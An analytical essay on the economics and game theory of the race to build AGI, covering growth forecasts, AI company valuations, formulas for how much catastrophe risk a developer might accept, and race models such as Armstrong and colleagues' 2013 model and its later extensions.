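No large economy has sustained growth near 30 per cent a year. A country that did would double its output every two years and eight months, compared with about 30 years in recent history. After 14 years, its output would be about 39 times the original level.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect nothing close to this for decades. In their model, production depends on many complementary tasks, so the slowest ones, which they call weak links, limit total output. An AI might design a hundred factories in an afternoon, but people would still have to approve the sites and pour the concrete. When they calibrated the model to American data, projected output was only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060.

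This result holds even if growth eventually speeds up. In one of their scenarios, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in finite time. In another, people always perform a few tasks and growth eventually falls back. Output per person is very similar in both for the first 75 years. They stress that their numbers are very preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry had been automated, and describe this as the weak link in their results.

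Other economists get very different answers by assuming more automation. Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated an economy with fully automated software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. They argue that bottlenecks do not change this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

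Both sides accept that weak links restrain growth while people still do essential work, and that growth could explode if machines did all of it. They disagree mainly about how soon machines will take over the last important tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, but itself predicts at least 30 per cent. If a leader with a quarter of world output grew at 13 per cent a year and everyone else at 3 per cent, its share would reach half after 12 years and 90 per cent after 36.

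One of the last tasks left to humans may be checking the AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent left to human oversight would limit growth. A government could remove this bottleneck overnight by checking less, which it couldn't do with a shortage of concrete. It would be under strong pressure to do so if it believed growth would decide the race.

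Weak links may also delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. An AI able to hack a financial system could cause great damage years before AI transforms manufacturing.

### What company valuations imply

A company's prize is the profit it can keep, which may be a small part of what its technology is worth to the world. Suppose investors value an AI developer at $1 trillion and want a return of 10 per cent a year. If it makes no profit for five years, it must then earn about $160 billion a year indefinitely to justify the price. The same valuation could also reflect a 10 per cent chance of profits ten times as large and a 90 per cent chance of none.

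High valuations are evidence that investors expect large profits, but not that they expect one company to take the whole market, because the same price is consistent with expecting several companies to share it. Comparing rivals' valuations doesn't distinguish the two expectations either. Three equally strong companies would each be worth a third of the total whether investors expected them to share the market or expected one of them to win it all but didn't know which.

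Companies have reasons to give generous estimates of the prize. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* discusses a filing in which a company estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80 per cent of it in business applications. The world market for IT and software is only $5 trillion to $6 trillion, so according to the essay, most of the rest would have to come from replacing the wages of office workers. A potential market is also the revenue a company would earn if it won every customer, not a forecast of its profit.

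Competition makes a lasting monopoly look unlikely for now. The leading American companies are within months of one another. Chinese developers are not much further behind, and they are strong in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If customers can get last spring's best model for the cost of running it, the leader can charge only for the improvement since then. DeepSeek's R1 model put pressure on prices in January 2025 by appearing to match American models at a fraction of the cost.

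CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) finds it very uncertain how much of the market such "good enough" models will take. They may take most of the market for routine office work. But a drug company might pay heavily for a model that is six months ahead if it helped the company find a new medicine before a competitor did. A developer could also keep its best model to itself and compete with its former customers, which would make its profits harder for rivals to erode.

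Davidson considers the extreme case in which one company outgrows the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company began with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its factories and machines would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that they would double only about once a year just after AGI, so the company would need more than eight years. He later judged the scenario more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first, but the company would still have to build quickly enough, without any government stepping in.

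## Why a larger prize makes a larger risk acceptable

A developer does not need to be sure of dominating the world, or even of making a profit, to take a serious risk for the chance of it. How much risk the chance could justify is a matter of simple arithmetic. Take one developer, which could be a company or a state, with a single rival and two options: race, or hold back and let the rival win. The calculation needs five numbers:

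- *W* is the value of winning.
- *L* is the value, to the developer, of the rival winning safely.
- *p* is the developer's chance of winning if it races.
- *r* is the risk of disaster if it races.
- *q* is the risk of disaster if it holds back and the rival wins.

A disaster is worth 0. If the developer races, it escapes disaster with probability 1 − *r* and then gets either *W* or *L*, so racing is worth (1 − *r*)(*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*). Holding back is worth (1 − *q*)*L*. Racing therefore pays if

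*r* < 1 − (1 − *q*)*L* / (*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*)

Suppose winning is worth 100, the developer has an even chance of winning, and the rival's victory would carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster. The largest acceptable risk then depends only on *L*:

| Value of the rival's safe victory (*L*) | Acceptable risk | Acceptable risk if the rival is perfectly safe (*q* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0% |
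| 80 | 20% | 11% |
| 50 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 70% | 67% |

The prize is 100 in every row, so the fear of coming second alone raises the acceptable risk from 10 per cent to 70 per cent. A developer that doesn't care who wins (*L* = 100) should race only if racing is no more dangerous than letting its rival build AGI.

A larger prize has the same effect, but only if the loser doesn't share in it. If *W* doubles to 200 while *L* stays at 80, the acceptable risk rises from 20 to 49 per cent. If *L* doubles as well, the acceptable risk stays at 20 per cent. Even a developer with a one in ten chance of winning should accept a 36 per cent risk if *L* is 20.

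Most real decisions are smaller than whether to race at all. Suppose a developer is already racing, with no risk of disaster so far, and could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent by skipping some safety tests. If *L* is 20, skipping them is worth it to the developer as long as it adds less than a 12 per cent risk of disaster. If *L* is 80, the limit is about 2 per cent.

The formula assumes that the rival is certain to win if the developer holds back, although the rival might fail or slow down too. It also leaves out the possibility that the two agree to slow down together. It treats *p* and *r* as known and separate, but nobody knows either value, and haste usually raises both. Finally, it keeps the rival's behaviour fixed, unlike game-theory models of the race.

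### Diminishing returns to wealth

*W* and *L* measure how much an outcome matters to whoever decides, which money measures poorly. Most people would benefit much less from their second billion dollars than from their first. If the prize were only wealth, a rich developer would have little reason to risk its survival for more.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this reasoning to a whole society with no rivals. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. (Jones says the 1 per cent is made up.) Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. For now, another year of AI is worth the risk, because it adds 10 per cent to consumption, while a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth six times consumption is an expected loss of only 6 per cent. But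 as people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and when it is worth ten times consumption, they should switch the AI off.

How soon that happens depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years. That would make people 55 times richer and carry a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the AI is twice as dangerous, society should not run it at all, for any value of γ that Jones tried.

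In a second version, society faces the whole risk at once, when it first adopts the AI. The largest risk it should accept depends on what it gets in return:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the results for γ = 1 unappealing, and much of economics uses higher values. With those, even infinite riches justify only a small risk. The model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. It also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, and would accept even less risk.

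The same reasoning applies to a race. When γ is 2, the average American has a well-being of 6 in the model, out of a maximum of 7. If the winner gets unlimited consumption and the loser keeps today's living standard, *W* is 7 and *L* is 6. With the same even odds and 10 per cent risk from the rival as before, the acceptable risk is 17 per cent. For someone who already consumes ten times the average, it is 11 per cent, only slightly more than they would accept if they didn't care who won. If AI executives and investors wanted only to consume more, the richest of them should be among the people least willing to take this risk.

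But people also want power and status, and they may keep wanting more of these long after more wealth has stopped mattering to them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions glory, profit and influence as private reasons for wanting AGI early. Only one developer can be first, and power over others is relative, so a rival's gain is a direct loss. Suppose half of what a founder wants is comfort, which they would still have in second place, and the other half is to be first. Then *L* is 50 and the acceptable risk is 40 per cent.

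It is hard to say how far this goes, because economists have many estimates of how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people but much less evidence about power. Even a very ambitious person may prefer being the second most powerful person alive to taking a large risk of death.

### Longer life as the prize

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk so much because longer life, unlike consumption, is what extinction takes away. Bostrom takes this idea much further, comparing building superintelligence to dangerous surgery on a patient who will die without it, since disease, ageing and other causes already kill 170,000 people a day.

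Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

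People might also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Bostrom allows for this by setting γ for years of life to 0.26, a typical value in health economics. On its own, that would lower the 97 per cent limit only to about 93 per cent.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom's advice is more cautious when he adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best delay is eight months when research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and 2.6 years when research halves it each year. Giving less weight to future years of life makes waiting more attractive, unless life after AGI is also much better than life today. Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely.

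A race makes it hard to pause for safety work. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI already exists, carries a 20 per cent risk, and becomes safer quickly once researchers can study the finished system. The best plan is to wait about 16 months, which would cut the risk to about 10 per cent. A developer with a two-month lead that insisted on staying first could cut it only to about 16 per cent. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using its lead for safety work, because this requires no new regulator and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he accepts that fierce competition leaves little time for it.

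Critics object mostly to what the calculation leaves out. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that it counts only people alive now and assumes they care mainly about their own well-being. Haggstrom writes that an average person is unlikely to accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

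In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that the choice of ethical framework determines the answer in advance, and that governments do care about people not yet born, as their plans for nuclear waste show. The reply was that governments spend far less on future people than on amenities for people alive today. Bostrom also commented that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. The choice greatly affects the results of Jones's model, in which giving more weight to future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90 per cent if AI also halves the death rate.

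Longer life, however, is a much better reason to build AGI than to be the first to build it. If a rival's AI cured ageing, the cure would probably spread, so *L* would rise along with *W*. When *W* is 100 and *L* is 20, the acceptable risk is 70 per cent. Adding 900 to both for the extra centuries of life lowers it to 14 per cent. Only someone who expected the rival to withhold the cure, or to take much longer to develop it, would have a reason to rush to beat a safer rival.

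The prospect of a cure could still make some individuals impatient. Bostrom notes that people who are old or ill have more to gain from an early launch, although they may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer. If a new technique cut the risk from 90 to 40 per cent, for example, such a person might launch a system they would otherwise have left alone.

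### Who pays for a disaster

A factory that pollutes a river keeps the profit while people downstream bear much of the harm. Economists call such harm an *externality*, and the race for AGI has a very large one, because the winner keeps much of the prize while a disaster would harm everyone.

Suppose that for both a developer and its rival, winning is worth 100, second place 20 and a disaster 0. If the developer races, it has an even chance of winning, but the risk of disaster rises from 10 to 20 per cent. If it doesn't race, the rival will come first unless there is a disaster. Racing raises the developer's expected value from 18 to 48, a gain of 30, while the rival loses 42. A third country that values either side's safe victory at 80 loses 8, and there are nearly 200 countries. The developer therefore benefits from racing even though the world as a whole loses, partly because much of the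 prize is taken from the rival.

If AGI cured diseases or made goods cheaper, most of the gain would go to people who had no part in building it, which by itself would give developers too little reason to build it. But this, too, is mainly an argument for having AGI at all, because a developer that builds it two months before an equally safe rival gives the rest of the world only two extra months of benefits.

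*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a two-player race in which each player weighs the harm a disaster would do to itself but not the equal harm to its rival. Tan argues that even the harm to itself may not deter a player, because it would suffer that harm whichever of them caused the disaster.

In the break-even formula, if the developer expects the same risk whether it races or holds back, *r* equals *q* and the chance of avoiding disaster cancels out. Racing is then the better choice whenever *W* is greater than *L*, whether the risk is 1 per cent or 90 per cent, so a developer could believe that AGI will probably kill everyone and still conclude that it should race.

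This depends on the developer's belief that its restraint would change nothing. If *L* is 80 and holding back would reduce the risk from 30 to 10 per cent, the developer should hold back, since the most it should accept is 20 per cent. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which makes waiting look worthless. "If we don't build it, someone else will" is a factual claim about how much the danger depends on the speaker, and it may well be false when the speaker is one of the few developers at the frontier.

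### When second place feels like a loss

People also take more risks when they think they are about to lose something. In an experiment published in 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. Four in five took the certain gain. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent chose the gamble, although it would cost them more on average.

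A developer that has led for years may treat first place as something it already owns. Second place then feels like a certain loss, and racing looks like a chance to avoid it. A developer that has always been behind might see second place as normal. If so, the leader could be more reckless than the follower, even though it has more time to be careful.

The effect on its own may be modest. Suppose racing guarantees victory, the rival is perfectly safe and *L* is 80, so the acceptable risk is 20 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman's later estimate of how people value losses of different sizes raises that to about 24 per cent. Their subjects chose between imaginary sums of money, and a government weighing the risk of extinction may think more carefully. The experiments make it plausible that a leader would gamble to stay ahead, but they don't show that it would accept a large risk of disaster.

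Ideology can lower *L* much further. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, support their warning about reckless officials with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the other side was worse than risking nuclear war. They write that several powers gambling like this at once would amount to "global Russian roulette".

Taken literally, the slogan means that a rival's victory is worse than death, which makes *L* negative. Under the formula, racing is then the better choice even if disaster is certain. Few people can really believe this. But a positive *L* can also lead to harm, and it may be much lower for leaders, who decide whether to race, than for the people they lead. If a ruling party would lose power after a rival's victory, its leaders might put *L* at 20, while citizens who expected to keep their homes and jobs might put it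 at 80. The leaders would accept a 70 per cent risk of disaster, and the citizens only 20 per cent.

### The belief that one's own victory is safer

A developer can also have unselfish reasons to race. Someone who cares only about the world, and thinks both sides would use AGI equally well, should race whenever that makes a disaster less likely. If they expect a careless rival to run a 40 per cent risk of disaster, they should accept any risk below 40 per cent themselves. A careful person who thinks their rivals are careless could therefore accept a risk they would otherwise find unacceptable.

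Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead is the national version of this argument. He wrote that a lead would leave time for safety work and let Washington negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the United States would treat safety as an important goal. They write that the Trump administration has declared its aim of global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. A lead helps only if the country that holds it is willing to give some of it up for safety, and the fear that justified the race also discourages doing so.

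Racing can also make the rival more dangerous. Suppose a rival left alone would run a 20 per cent risk of disaster, while a careful developer would run only 5 per cent. If the careful developer entered the race with an even chance of winning, and the rival's behaviour did not change, the overall risk would fall to 12.5 per cent. But if the competition led the rival to cut corners and doubled its risk to 40 per cent, the overall risk would rise to 22.5 per cent. The careful developer would then have increased the risk by joining, even though it is eight times safer than its rival.

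Developers' belief that they are safer than their rivals is convenient, because it allows people who want the prize for ordinary reasons to feel that they are making a sacrifice. Two rivals can both hold this belief sincerely, but they can't both be right. An outsider should therefore want evidence beyond the developer's own opinion. The claim may still be true, since some developers do take more care than others.

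### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer were unselfish, honest mistakes could lead to a launch that most of them opposed. Rendall and colleagues warn of the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious member of a group determines the outcome because any member can act alone.

Suppose five developers could each launch a dangerous system. None would launch if it knew the true risk, but each has a 10 per cent chance of underestimating it badly enough to launch. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten developers, it is 65 per cent. The developer that launches is likely to be the one that most underestimated the risk, so the most optimistic opinion in a group deserves extra suspicion.

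Real developers read the same research and hire from the same small group of experts, so their mistakes are probably correlated. This makes one developer less likely to be wrong alone, but makes all of them more likely to be wrong together. Developers could also agree to launch only if most of the others thought it was safe. A developer would find that promise much easier to keep if it didn't expect to lose everything by waiting.

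A larger prize makes the curse worse because it raises the risk each developer will accept, so a smaller mistake is enough to cause a launch. If the larger prize doubled each developer's chance of launching from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of the five launched would rise from 41 to 67 per cent.

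## Game-theory models of a race to AGI

A developer deciding how much risk to accept also has to guess what its rivals will do. If one company skips a month of testing, the others may do the same to keep up, and then no company has gained an advantage and every system is more dangerous. Game theorists study choices that depend on one another in this way, usually by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

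### The original race model

Much of the later work adapts a model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013, in which *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team draws a capability *c*, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

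A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. In the single developer's calculation, *W* was the value of winning and *L* the value of a rival's safe victory, so enmity is 1 − *L*/*W*. If *W* is 100 and *L* is 80, enmity is 0.2. If *W* doubles and *L* stays at 80, enmity rises to 0.6.

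The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. When μ is 10, skill almost entirely determines which team wins.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice and pick the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of an equally safe rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because its AI is now less safe in the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

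If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the same balancing gives (*n* − 1)*es* = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams choose more safety, but the most capable team still wins. The risk is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if μ is below *en* − *e* + 1.

If every team knows everyone's capability, only the top team's lead over the second, Δ (delta), matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore won't undercut the leader if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader chooses that level of safety, and takes full precautions once its lead reaches *e*. When μ is at most *e*,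 the risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). When μ is larger, the risk exceeds that formula by (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ), because a lead beyond *e* cannot raise safety above 1.

With μ at 1, the risk of disaster is:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
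| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AGI, so these results are properties of the model, not forecasts, and the patterns are more useful than the numbers.

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions out of desperation, and slightly stronger teams then have to cut theirs to stay ahead of it.

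Halving enmity removes the risk if two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. A team that gives up one percentage point of safety raises its chance of winning by one point, but with enmity halved, that is worth only half a point. The team also loses one point of safety in the half of races that it wins. The gain and the loss are equal even at full safety, so neither team has a reason to reduce its precautions. If capabilities are public, the risk is 42 per cent. The leader takes full precautions when it can see that it is at least 0.5 ahead, which happens in a quarter of races. A team that knows only its own capability can never be sure of such a lead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.67 even if it draws the highest possible capability.

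Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in two ways. With five uninformed teams, each wins only a fifth of races, so it loses less by cutting safety. When information is public, the top team's average lead falls from a third to a sixth.

At maximum enmity, the last two columns match only when μ is 1 or less. If two teams compete at that enmity with μ at 4, the risk is zero when they know neither team's capability, 8 per cent when each knows only its own and 23 per cent when each knows both. The risk is higher with public information because the winner takes large risks when two strong teams are close in capability, whereas with private information it does so only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. Extra teams can therefore occasionally reduce the risk under private information, since they make it less likely that every team is weak. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, for example,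 the risk under private information is 3 per cent with two teams but 1.3 per cent with five.

A larger prize sharply increases the risk. For two teams with public information and μ at 1, the risk rises from 19 to 48 per cent when doubling the prize raises enmity from 0.2 to 0.6.

### How surely a small edge wins

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes winning partly a matter of chance. Two states compete, and a state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × its lead in score)), where exp is the exponential function and *m* is *decisiveness*. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6 and 99 per cent when *m* is 50.

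Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting safety then does more to raise the chance of victory. It also affects whether public information makes the race safer. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. When luck plays a large part, the calming effect is stronger, and public information is safer than private. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous only when *m* rises above 6. The 2013 finding that knowing too much about rivals can be dangerous therefore depends on the model's assumption that a tiny edge settles the race.

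Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. By that reasoning, a race to AGI would be highly decisive if larger and better-trained versions of today's models were enough to reach it. The leading companies can already see from public benchmarks how close they are to one another, although each may have a stronger model it hasn't released.

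In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states that learn more about a technology as the race goes on. Each can deploy it early or wait until it understands the risks better. A state that is far behind has little to gain from cutting corners, so it waits. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it will risk deploying an unsafe system. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, so a clear lead can be riskier than a tie. This cannot happen in the 2013 model. The results differ because a laggard in the newer model can deploy before it has caught up and win by luck.

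### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

People who say "if we don't build it, they will" often have the *prisoner's dilemma* in mind. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race fits this game.

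In one model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

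Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, so the left side is 20. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| What the countries do | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, each country is better off accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. When *c* is 30, each country should do what it expects its rival to do. Economists call this a coordination game, and the main problem is trust. If the first country's prize then rises to 200, with *B* still at 20, the left side becomes 45 and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

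Katzke and Futerman (2024) also argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a trust dilemma. They think the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous.

Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large *c* is, because the model assumes that the full cost falls on everyone as soon as one country accelerates. The second country therefore adds no danger by joining in. If joining in added more than 20 to the expected harm in the example, a country should hold back even if its rival accelerated. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change.

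In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round, and AGI may arrive in any round. Each country can then promise restraint and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks its promise. When *c* is 10, a country that cheats expects 70 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it doesn't, compared with 60 for keeping the promise. If countries earn the same at either pace in the meantime, cheating is the better choice only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 50 per cent.

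In a repeated game, a round lasts as long as it takes to notice that a rival has accelerated. If inspectors could detect an acceleration within a month, AGI would be unlikely to arrive before they noticed, and restraint could hold even in a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint might fail if detection took two years. Restraint also becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, so an agreement could work for years and then collapse shortly before AGI arrives.

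Other researchers use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the most successful strategies instead of calculating their best move. A safe strategy therefore spreads only if it is rewarded. Abraham and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues (2021) on how rewards, punishments and sanctions between peers can promote cooperation in such races. The outcome depends on whether players can see who behaved safely and are willing to act on that information.

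Repeating the game does not always make cooperation more likely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but in a single round both choose sabotage. Adding repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of AGI to more actors.

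### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

In the RAND model, a large enough danger gives both countries a reason to hold back. Tan reaches the opposite conclusion for a race that is already under way. Suppose AGI costs $1 trillion to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of working. If it works, the first side to deploy it gets $10 trillion and the second gets nothing. If it fails, each side loses $100 trillion.

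Deploying first is worth −$13 trillion on average (a gain of 8, minus 20 for the expected loss from a disaster and 1 for the cost of deploying). Letting the rival deploy is worth −$20 trillion. Each side therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Going first is better whenever AGI is worth more than $1.25 trillion, but the expected benefits exceed the costs only above $26.25 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a disaster cost twice as much, the region would extend to $51.25 trillion.

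The result depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy immediately and at the same risk. In the example, a 35 per cent chance that the rival would also wait is enough to make waiting the better choice.

The less a developer trusts its rival's AI to work, the more likely the rival must be to wait before waiting makes sense for the developer. If the developer puts the chance that the rival's AI would work at 70 per cent instead of 80, letting the rival go first is worth −$30 trillion, and the developer should wait only if the rival is at least 57 per cent likely to wait too. Under these assumptions, the people who most fear a disaster may also be the most eager to deploy first.

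Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that self-interest could also lead countries to pause. In their model, each of two countries either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage over the loser, from 0 to 1. Uncertainty, σ (sigma), is the inverse of decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10.

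For two equally capable countries, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | *C* above which a mutual pause is stable | *C* above which a country should pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If the winner takes everything and a small edge is fairly decisive, a catastrophe has to be 1.6 times as bad as victory is good before two countries can trust each other to pause. A pause is easier if the winner gains a smaller advantage or if luck plays a larger part in who wins.

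Roussel and colleagues attribute the result to letting the loss from a catastrophe exceed the gain from victory. But the 2013 model can represent the same preferences. On a scale where a catastrophe is worth 0 and victory 1, enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*), and by the first row of the table, a mutual pause is stable when enmity is below 0.39. Roussel and colleagues' more distinctive assumption is that players choose between racing and a pause that removes all the risk. If a pause only halved the risk, it would be much less attractive.

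They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, governments and the public see loss of control as increasingly harmful. They cite public letters, safety summits and polls, including one in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity. This evidence shows growing concern, but in the model *C* has to be high for whoever decides whether to race, and leaders may have more to lose from a rival's victory than the public does.

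### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should stay ahead partly so that it could spend some of its lead on safety. The 2013 model gives this argument some support. When capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, so it spends any extra lead on precautions until it is fully safe.

Suppose that taking every precaution delays AGI by a year compared with taking none. If enmity is 0.5, a leader needs to be six months ahead to take every precaution. A lead shorter than the full year is enough because a rival that dropped all its precautions to catch up would be certain to cause a disaster if it won. A leader only two months ahead would choose a safety level of 0.33.

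By this measure, the American lead over China of six to seven months might be just enough, while the gaps between the leading American companies are far too small. If full precautions took three years, however, a six-month lead would allow a safety level of only 0.33. With a one-year delay, the necessary lead rises from about two and a half months when enmity is 0.2 to almost ten months when it is 0.8. Greater fear of coming second therefore makes people want a lead more, but reduces the safety that a given lead allows.

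The model also assigns capability by chance, before the teams choose their precautions. A country that gains its lead by skipping safety work has already given up the safety that the lead was supposed to allow. It could instead get ahead by buying more chips or protecting its models from theft. That doesn't have to make its systems less safe, so the result is a better argument for good security than for haste.

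Even a developer with a comfortable lead might not use it for safety. In the model, winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, so the leader has no other use for its lead. A real leader could use the time to sell its products, develop weapons or extend the lead further. If it expected an intelligence explosion, giving up three months just beforehand could mean losing years' worth of progress. When Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would make safety a priority, they are therefore questioning one of the model's basic assumptions.

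A country's lead also isn't controlled by a single decision-maker. If OpenAI is only two months behind Anthropic, Anthropic cannot spend six months on safety without losing its lead, even if China is far behind. Unless the companies slow down together or the government makes them, what matters to each company is its lead over its nearest rival. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as one player but acknowledge that it contains many smaller contests.

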